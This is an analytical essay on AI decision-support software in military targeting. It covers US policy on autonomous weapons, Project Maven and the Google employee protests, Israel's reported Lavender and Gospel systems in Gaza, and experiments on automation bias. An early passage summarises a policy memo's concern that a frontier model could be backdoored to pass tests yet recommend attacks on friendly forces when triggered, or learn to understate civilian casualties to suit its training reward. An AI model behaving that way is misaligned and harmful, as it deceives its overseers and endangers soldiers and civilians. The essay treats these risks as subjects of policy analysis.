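In their 2026 policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways call decision-support software a neglected source of military AI risk. They attribute the neglect to a "flawed presumption" that these systems preserve human judgement because they only shape the use of force. Their explanation resembles the idea that the killer-robot framing reassured people about software with a human in the loop, but they offer no evidence of what officials presumed. The directive's text suggests the simpler explanation that its drafters were writing a policy on weapons.

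Their main concern is software built on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. An enemy could corrupt a model's training data or feed the model false sensor readings. Someone could also tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but recommends attacks on friendly forces when a particular trigger appears.

Models can also fail without enemy interference. A model rewarded in training for targets that are easy to confirm may learn to rank those above more valuable ones. It may understate civilian casualties because a higher figure would hinder the mission, or recommend escalation because it gives too little weight to political consequences. Users may miss these errors because of automation bias, because the output matches what they expected, or because they are out of practice at doing the analysis themselves.

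Researchers have observed the technical failures in experiments with frontier models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite no military operation in which one of them caused a mistaken attack, so how often they would occur in war is unknown. They propose amending Directive 3000.09 to require:

- a named person in the chain of command who is accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations;
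- careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle;
- logs and readable records of the model's reasoning;
- legal reviews of decision-support systems as a means or method of warfare.

Naming an accountable person and keeping logs would be fairly easy, and both would help investigators after a mistaken strike. Careful review is harder to guarantee. An officer with eighty entries to clear would need more colleagues or a shorter list, but armed forces buy the software largely to save staff time. Records of a model's reasoning are useful only if they reflect what produced the recommendation. Testing also has limits. Rosen and Anderson-Samways themselves warn that hidden behaviour can survive standard safety checks.

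### The case for leaving software out

A directive on weapons may be the wrong place to regulate analytical software. The same program might track supplies, draw maps and rank targets, so it is hard to decide when it would need approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials. Developers also update software much more often than missiles. If the directive's rule on substantial changes applied, a new model could require another review, and people could die during the delay if the new version would have detected civilians that the old one missed.

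Existing targeting rules also bind the officer, no matter how a target came to their attention. The Pentagon used similar reasoning when it excluded cyber systems from the 2023 directive. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who had run the survey experiment on autonomous weapons and was by then a Pentagon official, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems.

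These are strong arguments against putting targeting software through the senior review, but weaker ones against testing it, keeping logs and conducting a legal review. The directive already makes this distinction for semi-autonomous weapons, which skip the senior review but still need tests and a legal review. The Pentagon could do the same for software that nominates particular targets or estimates the civilian harm from attacking them, and leave its other analytical software alone.

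### Attempts to change the directive in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that congressional Democrats feared the administration wanted to undermine safety protocols and human input. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that he was concerned a rapid update could compress testing or limit human judgement. The deadline passed in early September, but no new text appears to be public, so the 2023 version is still the latest available.

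Some proposals would extend the directive's definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that commands munitions and can select and engage targets without a human. Its aim is to help US forces field such software faster. This definition would still leave out the grain-store list, because an officer approves each entry. But the paper would also cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which could include the list and much other software. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), in the legal journal Just Security, favours a more modest update.

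Members of Congress have addressed decision support more directly. A House draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would require guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including in target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would write the directive's review process into law and require records of the data and logic behind target selection, as well as a repository of failures and near misses. It would also require the Pentagon's operational test office to check that the systems work, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

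### Whether Article 36 covers the software

Legal reviews could apply to targeting software even if the Pentagon never amends its directive. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol and reviews weapons under its own policies. The protocol does not define "means" or "method", and it does not require states to publish their reviews.

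The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska argues that the duty to review weapons also covers technology such as AI decision-support systems. Blanchard and Bruun report that the ICRC takes a similar view. The purpose of the reviews supports this interpretation, because states are supposed to find out before a war whether a new way of fighting would break the law. Software that produces target lists could change who gets attacked more than a new type of bomb would.

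Under a narrower interpretation, reviews cover only the things that cause harm and the tactics for using them, and a target list is just intelligence. This spares lawyers from reviewing every map and spreadsheet that influences an attack. A reasonable limit would be to review software only if it singles out a person or object for attack, or informs a legal judgement about a particular attack. This would cover the grain-store software but not a road map.

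A legal review of software that ranks targets might not achieve much. Such software is rarely unlawful in itself, so reviewers who asked only whether its use was prohibited would nearly always approve it. For the review to be useful, they would need to set conditions, such as limits on how old the data may be and requirements for what independent evidence an officer must see, and repeat the review when the model changed.

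### Britain's broader rule

Britain has ratified Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds it. The Ministry of Defence's main policy on AI, Joint Service Publication 936, dates from November 2024 and covers AI across defence, including software that is not part of a weapon. Britain faced the same campaign as the United States, which suggests that the campaign's focus on killer robots does not prevent a government from writing broader rules.

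The British standard is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. "Oversight" is arguably weaker than the American "judgment", since a person can oversee a process without making each decision. Neither standard specifies how much time or information an officer needs.

*Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, November 2026) raised concerns about human control in Britain's targeting plans and criticised the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry cannot tell whether strikes on software-recommended targets kill more civilians than other strikes.

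## Project Maven and the Google protest

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to label objects in drone video for human analysts. Maven is the main early case of decision-support software that drew public scrutiny. The protesters got Google to leave, but the programme continued and produced the Maven Smart System, which more than 100,000 people now use.

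### Too much video, too few analysts

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch, and some of it went unreviewed. To illustrate the scale, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), quotes an executive of the satellite company Maxar. He estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of Maxar's images.

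Bob Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up a team in 2017 to apply AI to such problems. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) credits much of the plan to Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer who had urged Work to focus on AI and then ran the team. Its first job was to train image-recognition software. By December 2017, people had labelled 150,000 images by hand for this, according to the online encyclopedia article *Project Maven*.

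Special operations forces in the Middle East tried the software on video from the ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone, and the Pentagon planned to extend it to the larger Predator and Reaper. The software marked objects of interest for human analysts to examine. But Cukor said people and computers would work together to "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects", so he evidently did not see Maven as separate from weapons.

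### What the protesters objected to

Google supplied software and engineering expertise. Concern spread among its staff after an engineer, Liz Fong-Jones, wrote about the contract on an internal blog. Many engineers feared that the military would use the technology to single out targets for killing, according to an account reproduced by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. By April 2018 more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, according to a New York Times report excerpted by CNAS, an American think tank.

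The employees began their letter, which IT-Online (2018) published in full, by saying that "Google should not be in the business of war". That objection applies whether or not a human makes the final decision. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or launch weapons. The employees replied that this excluded only a narrow set of direct uses, and that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it to assist with those tasks. They considered it unacceptable to help with military surveillance "and potentially lethal outcomes". They did not mention autonomous weapons or ask for a human to approve each strike.

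Greene's assurance did not satisfy the signatories, though it is the kind of defence one would expect if the debate on killer robots had taught people to worry only about machines that attack by themselves. The campaign's framing had therefore not stopped the signatories from objecting to software that helps people choose targets.

However, the employees wrote almost nothing about how image analysis could go wrong. They did not discuss error rates, or analysts who trust the software's labels too readily. Much of the letter concerned Google itself, including its brand, its ability to recruit and its users' trust. The employees asked the company to cancel the project and promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". Google could meet those demands by withdrawing, which would not make the software any safer if another company built it.

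The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which Noel Sharkey had co-founded, published a letter from academics supporting the Google employees on its website. Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* reports that the letter began with more than 90 signatories. By 25 June 2018 it had 1,179, including Sharkey and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, according to ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*. Peter Asaro and Lucy Suchman, who helped write the letter, had testified at the UN about autonomous weapons.

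The academics objected to existing practice as well as to future weapons. They argued that Maven would involve Google in targeted killing, including signature strikes. They were also concerned about racial and gender bias, especially the classing of all adult men as militants. In their view, these problems "cannot be reduced to the accuracy of image analysis algorithms".

The academics then warned that as commanders came to trust Maven's software, they would be tempted to weaken or remove human review. The Pentagon already planned to install image analysis on drones, including armed ones, and the academics thought it would then be a "short step" to letting drones kill without supervision.

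The academics asked Google to end the contract, to renounce military technology and the military use of personal data, and to support a ban on autonomous weapons. The ban was the only international rule among their demands, probably because a campaign for one already existed. There was no comparable campaign for rules on how people select targets using software, although the academics had just explained why such rules might be needed.

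The protest's concern with autonomous weapons therefore came mainly from academics who already worked on the issue. Daan Kayser of PAX later cited the employees' protest as evidence that scientists were worried about such weapons, but that description fits the academics' letter better than the employees' own.

Google's managers also worried that the media would associate the contract with weapons, although it was for analysing video. In an internal email reported by Fortune (2018), Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, wrote that she did not know what would happen if the media took up the theme that Google was "secretly building AI weapons" or technologies to enable them.

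### Google's pledge and its removal

Several employees resigned over the Project Maven contract, according to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reports that the company published a set of AI principles days later, in June 2018.

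In the principles, Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". It said it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

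Google's pledge was less than the employees had asked for, and it was clearer about weapons than about the decision-support software that had prompted it. It is uncertain whether the pledge would have excluded Maven. Google could have argued that the principal purpose of labelling video was to gather intelligence, and that any injury would come later, after a human acted on it. The word "directly" creates the same uncertainty for any software whose recommendations a human must approve.

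Google removed the promises in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In its *Responsible AI* post, the company explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. The new principles commit Google to weighing benefits against risks and staying consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but they do not exclude any particular military use.

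In spring 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". According to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026), more than 600 employees signed a letter against such work, citing lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance but adding that their concern "extends beyond" these. Autonomous weapons were the first example in this letter, though the 2018 letter had not mentioned them.

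The agreement has a similar emphasis. Nolan reports that it includes a clause under which the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts doubted Google could enforce the clause. Even if Google could, the clause would not cover software that recommends targets abroad to an officer who approves them. A Google researcher told Nolan that current language models are too large and slow to run on something like a drone, which suggests decision support is the more immediate use.

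This time Google did not back down. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from the company over Maven, blamed layoffs, which had weakened staff, and the closure of many internal mailing lists, which had made it harder to organise. Several competitors had also accepted similar terms. Employees had unusual influence over Google in 2018, but they never had much over the Pentagon.

### From video analysis to artillery

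Palantir, a data analytics company, became Maven's main industry partner soon after Google left. The programme's purpose also changed. The Army first assigned a military intelligence brigade to work with Cukor's team, but Cukor wanted to connect intelligence with operations. The 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, was willing to work with him, and its artillery specialists developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco found that the shift towards operations caused friction because it diverted technology and money from intelligence analysis.

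In a 2020 test, Maven sent fire orders to a HIMARS rocket launcher, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Google's technology may have played no part in this, but the employees were right that a programme for analysing images could soon help to launch weapons. The academics' prediction that humans would lose control has less support so far. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said humans always made the final decision to strike. The following month the Pentagon reportedly approved a targeting doctrine that would bring the prediction closer to coming true.

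At least 21 companies helped build the system in 90-day cycles of development and testing. Palantir became a joint lead contractor because it supplied most of the interface and the software that moves targets between users. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed how the team managed its contracts and mainly asked it to document its methods better. The review did not settle whether the software helped people choose the right targets.

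In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir, worth up to $480 million, for the Maven Smart System. The contract was to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's limit to nearly $1.3 billion. The number of users grew from more than 20,000 in May 2025 to about 50,000 in January 2026. By September 2026, after the war with Iran had begun, there were more than 100,000, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

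On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record by the end of September. A programme of record has its own line in the defence budget and is much harder to abandon than an experiment. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for the system and the Joint Fires Network, a related platform. The Marine Corps expanded its licences from 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Poland has also bought the software (Adamowski, November 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

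The new status could improve oversight. Feinberg wrote that it would ensure rigorous testing and clear accountability. Emelia Probasco, whose 2024 study traced the system's development, told DefenseScoop (*Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2*, 2026) that Maven had lacked formal training because it was not a programme of record. Tens of thousands of people were therefore using it before the armed forces had standard training. She also thought that Maven had grown so quickly because it had so little structure.

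Outsiders still know little about how forces use Maven Smart System. The Pentagon declined to answer questions about the transition, citing operational security, and Palantir referred questions to the Pentagon. In DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), a former senior defense official complained that people were making "assumptions and inferences about lethal autonomous weapons systems" because officials had not explained how they used AI. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, the idea of killer robots can also draw attention to decision-support software, because people mistake the software for autonomous weapons.

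### How Maven Smart System works

The system puts work that once required separate programs into one map-based interface. The table, based on descriptions by CSIS and Probasco, shows how a target moves through the system.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Data feeds | Combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and other sources | Choose which information to display |
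| Detection | Uses computer vision to find objects and put yellow boxes around possible targets | Check the labels |
| Target management | Moves a selected detection into a shared workflow and tracks it | Decide whether it is a valid target and how urgent it is |
| Strike options | Suggests and ranks aircraft or other weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike | Compare the options and choose one |
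| Order | Passes the request up the chain of command and the order to the unit that will fire | Approve and carry out the strike |
| Assessment | Displays new surveillance and stores damage reports | Judge what the strike achieved |

In 2024 the version of Maven at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Cukor has said that before such tools, analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

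Putting everything in one place saves a lot of time, but it may also let mistakes spread further. Moving detections by hand was tedious, but it gave several people a reason to look at them. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists collateral damage estimation among the targeting tasks that AI tools can support, so the cascade of errors that the ICRC described could happen on a single screen.

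Language models also let users ask questions in ordinary English and work with text. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. They can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections. Palantir's tools let users ask questions about documents they have uploaded and build assistants for particular tasks, and another tool helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies. Anthropic's Claude has been the underlying model.

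An analyst can often check a yellow box by looking at the picture inside it. A model's conclusion about an enemy commander's intentions is much harder to check, because the analyst would have to read the reports behind it, which is the work the model was supposed to save. Language models could therefore make a human's approval less informed even if they make fewer mistakes than the analyst would.

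### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known measure of Maven's performance comes from Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She wrote that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, had used the system to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from Operation Iraqi Freedom, the American war in Iraq that began in 2003. That earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history.

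Her team held anonymous interviews with current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and observed one development exercise. She did not publish the data behind the comparison or define "performance", though the corps' commander judged the project by the efficiency of its targeting. The exercises used practice targets, whereas the cell in Iraq worked in a real war. The saving in staff may well be large, but the figure is an informed assessment of efficiency, and readers can infer little from it about accuracy or civilian harm.

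Chad Wahlquist, Maven's chief architect at Palantir, has also described 20 people doing what once took 2,000 intelligence officers. He said only that he had "seen stats", so he may have been repeating the same comparison. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency gave Manson a different measure, also of speed, saying that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold increase.

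Few figures on Maven's accuracy are public. In tests, it identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the corps. It did worse outside deserts, which featured heavily in its training data. CSIS reports that performance has improved dramatically since Probasco's assessment, but no comparable figures for the current version appear to be public.

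Army leaders hoped Maven would help them make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people split the work equally, with one person per target, they would have 72 seconds for each decision. If two people had to review every target, each person would have 36 seconds. That might be enough for a tank in open desert, but a building whose use may have changed in the past three weeks would need longer.

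### The case for the software

Stanley defends Maven partly on the grounds that unaided analysts "get tired, they get distracted, they miss things" after hours in front of a screen. Software can also examine footage that nobody would otherwise watch, which could reveal civilians as well as enemies. Maven's map can show where civilians and friendly forces are while an officer chooses how to attack. CSIS argues that the system can therefore speed up decisions without reducing the quality of analysis or judgement.

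Probasco adds that staff who do the work by hand have many chances to make mistakes as they gather data, seek permission and match weapons to targets. She also found evidence that soldiers did not simply trust the algorithms. They noticed when changes in the weather made detection worse, asked developers to improve it, and switched algorithms off when their accuracy fell. This is encouraging, although the soldiers were helping to develop the system and had engineers working beside them. Most of the 100,000 people who now have accounts will not have that support.

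Maven's supporters argue persuasively that it improves analysis, because video that nobody watches cannot inform decisions. They also argue that it makes attacks more precise, but that claim needs evidence about wrongly identified targets and civilian deaths, and they have mostly offered figures on speed and staffing. Google's employees did not dispute that the technology might make drone strikes more accurate, but they did not want to help carry them out.

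Commanders can use the time that Maven saves either to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets. RUSI warns that armed forces may be giving up deliberation to gain speed. A cell of 200 people would be a tenth of the size of the one in Iraq and still have ten times as many people to check targets as the cell of 20. But Palantir has advertised the cell of 20, and at a conference in September 2026 Stanley illustrated Maven's success by saying that it had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

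## Target generation in Gaza

Israel attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of its war in Gaza, according to military figures in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*. That is nearly 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in its 2021 operation there and at most 122 a day in 2014. The war followed the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240. +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, and its partner Local Call published intelligence officers' accounts of three programs that helped produce the targets. These accounts are a large part of why decision-support systems became a public issue.

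### Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

Gospel recommended buildings to attack, Lavender rated people, and "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a listed person came home. The table summarises the officers' descriptions.

| | Gospel | Lavender | "Where's Daddy?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Large volumes of intelligence | Surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents | Names that officers entered from target lists, and tracking data on those people |
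| Output | Buildings to attack, including homes | A rating from 1 to 100 for how likely a person was to be a militant | An alert when someone on the list entered the family home |
| Human step | Someone looked over each target, often briefly | For junior targets, an officer checked that the person was a man | An officer marked the house for bombing |
| Use | Strikes on buildings | Lists of people to kill | The place and time of the strike |

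The Israeli military has spoken openly about Gospel, whose Hebrew name is Habsora. In November 2023 it said the system used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", and a senior intelligence official said it allowed precise strikes with minimal harm to non-combatants. Earlier that year, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said that Israel once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new "machine" produced 100 a day in 2021. His figures measure output, as do most of the figures for Maven. A member of the targeting division told +972 Magazine that there was "no time to delve deep into the target" and that staff were judged by how many targets they produced.

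Much less was public about Lavender until +972 Magazine published *‘Lavender’* (2024), the journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation, based on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war. The officers said that developers gave the program data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that it searched the rest of the population for people with similar characteristics. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, suggests characteristics that such a system could use, including belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

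Many civilians do these things, especially in a war. One source who had worked with Lavender's developers said they had also trained it on data about civil defence workers, which made it more likely to pick out civilians by mistake. Officers reported that it sometimes flagged police, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people who had acquired a militant's old phone.

Officers set the threshold rating above which a person became a potential target. According to B., a senior officer, the list reached about 37,000 people at its peak, but the number changed constantly with the threshold. Officers lowered the threshold when they ran short of targets.

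About two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. Staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that the program was right about 90 per cent of the time. For junior targets, the sources said, the only remaining check on identity was to confirm that the person was male, for instance by listening to a voice recording. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. An assessment of civilian harm followed the identity check.

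"Where's Daddy?" then tracked thousands of people at once. The officers said the army preferred to attack suspected militants at home because homes were easier to find, and it usually did so at night, when their families were there. The system therefore had a large effect on who died with the suspects, although it did not determine who counted as a militant. For junior targets, the army used unguided bombs, which were cheaper and could bring down the whole house. One officer added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Sometimes nobody checked again that the target was still home, and the bomb hit after they had left.

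The sources disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One said it stopped after only a week or two, to save bombs. Others said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and that a few weeks later the tracking lists had grown to include everyone Lavender had listed. It is therefore unclear how many strikes relied on Lavender.

### The military's denial

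The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the officers' account. It told the Guardian, which had received the testimony from +972, that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces could attack. The IDF said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh civilian harm case by case. It also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

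The IDF's claim about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, "Colonel Yoav". According to +972 Magazine, which obtained a recording, the colonel described a system that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants, with a threshold for attacking them, and stressed that people made the final decisions. The rest of the IDF's reply could be accurate even if the officers were telling the truth, because the IDF was describing its directives and the officers were describing what they did.

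RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, written about nine months into the war, judged, based on the evidence, that the military had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. It added that nobody could fully assess the claims without access to the systems.

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) argue that the best-known detail from early reports, that officers had only seconds to decide, was probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, they argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. The 20-second figure does come from a single officer describing his routine with junior targets at one stage of the war. But several sources said they had to check only the target's sex, and an officer with more time would still have had no duty to look further.

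### Ten per cent of 37,000 names

An error rate of 10 per cent across 37,000 names would mean that Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. If the army checked 300 names, sampling error alone means the true number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 2,400 to 5,000. The threshold for marking someone probably matters more. Lowering it adds people who resemble known militants less closely, so the error rate was probably higher when the list was longest. The measured error rate also depended on the definition of a militant. If the staff who checked the sample counted a police officer on the Hamas government's payroll as a member, they would have recorded a correct match.

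None of this shows how many people died because of Lavender's mistakes. The army did not attack everyone on the list, and strikes on correctly identified militants also killed civilians. Suppose, for illustration, that it bombed the homes of 1,000 people from the list, and that each strike killed the target and five civilians. If 100 of the targets were civilians marked by mistake, 5,100 civilians would have died. Without those mistakes, the 600 people killed in the 100 wrongly targeted homes would have been spared, but the other 4,500 civilians would still have died in strikes on correctly identified militants.

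### Rules of engagement

The example supports the objection that commanders' rules mattered more than the software. Two of +972's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. B. said the limit later fell to five, which made attacks much harder to approve, and then rose again. To kill a senior commander, the army sometimes accepted more than 100 civilian deaths. By comparison, Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the American-led war against Islamic State, said the limit for killing a low-level commander was typically zero. A strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command.

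Other choices had little to do with identifying individuals. The Israeli military classed 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days as "power targets", which are high-rises and public buildings. Sources told +972 Magazine that these strikes were meant to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. The IDF's spokesman said on 9 October that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". All this happened before the army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists. *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, an essay reposted by Jews for Justice for Palestinians, also stresses human choices, though it calls the war a "fundamentally high-tech killing campaign".

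Permissive rules raise the number of people killed in each strike, but faster target production can also raise the death toll by allowing more strikes. Intelligence sources said that in 2014 and 2021 the air force ran out of targets with military value within a few weeks. It did not run out in 2023. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI also gave mass bombing "the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions". The rules probably explain most of the civilian deaths in each strike on a home, but without the software the army would have struggled to apply them to so many homes.

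### Whether the officer's approval was control

B. said he had "zero added value as a human" when he approved Lavender's targets, a slight exaggeration because his check could catch one kind of mistake. If a militant had given his phone to his wife, B. would hear a woman's voice and reject the target. If the militant had given it to his son or brother, B. would hear a man and approve the strike, which he said happened often.

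The officers gave some reasons for the arrangement. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another source said that in a war there was no time to investigate every junior militant, so the army had to accept some errors. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours, or two long days for ten officers. At an hour each, they would take 100 officers about a month of 12-hour days. That would have slowed the bombing considerably, but it was not obviously beyond an army whose targeting division already had hundreds of staff, so the time spent on each check partly reflected a decision about how much effort a junior target deserved.

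B.'s routine corresponds to level 3 on Noel Sharkey's scale, which Sharkey considered unacceptable. Commanders still had much control over the bombing as a whole, since they decided who counted as a militant, where to set the threshold and how many civilian deaths they would accept. But it seems that nobody had the job of judging whether a particular junior target was a militant. Without that judgement, human approval of every decision does not amount to meaningful control over the attack.

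### Experiments on trust in machines

Automation bias is the usual explanation for why people approve a computer's mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested it on 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, randomly right or wrong, that the survey attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could keep or change their answer.

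People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a little more background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while complete beginners distrust it. The rates combine good and bad advice, so they measure people's willingness to follow a machine, not how many mistakes result.

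In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8 per cent chance of switching to the wrong answer, against 18 per cent for the others. Training may explain the difference, but the two surveys were three years apart and the cadets were better at the task to begin with.

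The results were less encouraging when people had no way to check the advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to recall the mark. A robot that had warned them it could be wrong then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answers in 58 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. Online, their accuracy in those cases fell from 65 to 41 per cent.

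| Study | Participants | Response to the machine | Could they check its advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Changed their answer after AI advice, right or wrong, in 16 to 25% of cases | In the easier rounds |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | Switched to the AI's wrong answer in about 8% (cadets) and 18% (public) of cases | Yes |
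| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 in a laboratory, 423 online | Reversed their answer after random disagreement in 58% and 67% of cases | No |

The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the pattern suggests that people resist bad advice better when they have evidence of their own. Lavender's users reportedly did not have to look at the evidence. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive a recommendation, or showing it only on request, but neither is possible when an officer starts from a list of names the software has already marked.

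People can also trust machines too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew rejected correct information from its combat system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner. They also report that the cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That figure looks too high. The cadets' 516 trials are almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they received AI advice, so the count seems to include rounds in which the AI gave the same answer they had. In those rounds, a cadet who kept a correct answer would be counted as having rejected correct advice.

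Unlike B., none of the participants had a superior demanding more targets. The sources also said they were expected to treat Lavender's output essentially as an order. Kahn and colleagues point out that when procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the fault lies with the organisation rather than individual bias. The US Political Declaration recommends training against automation bias, but this would not have helped officers who had been told to accept the list.

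### The legal argument

The IDF holds that any member of an organised armed group such as Hamas's military wing is a lawful target. An officer who criticised the bombing agreed that killing Hamas soldiers was "clearly permitted". The dispute is about how sure the army had to be that someone was a member, and how many other people it could kill along with him.

The laws of war set no minimum accuracy for identifying targets. Under Additional Protocol I, attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and the presumption of civilian status in case of doubt protects people as well as buildings. Israel has not ratified the protocol, but the basic duties of distinction and proportionality also bind it as customary law. One source said that officers who were unsure about a target could go ahead because "statistically it's fine". That reasoning is hard to defend if a quick look at the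 file would have settled the doubt, because the duty to verify applies to each attack rather than to the average of thousands.

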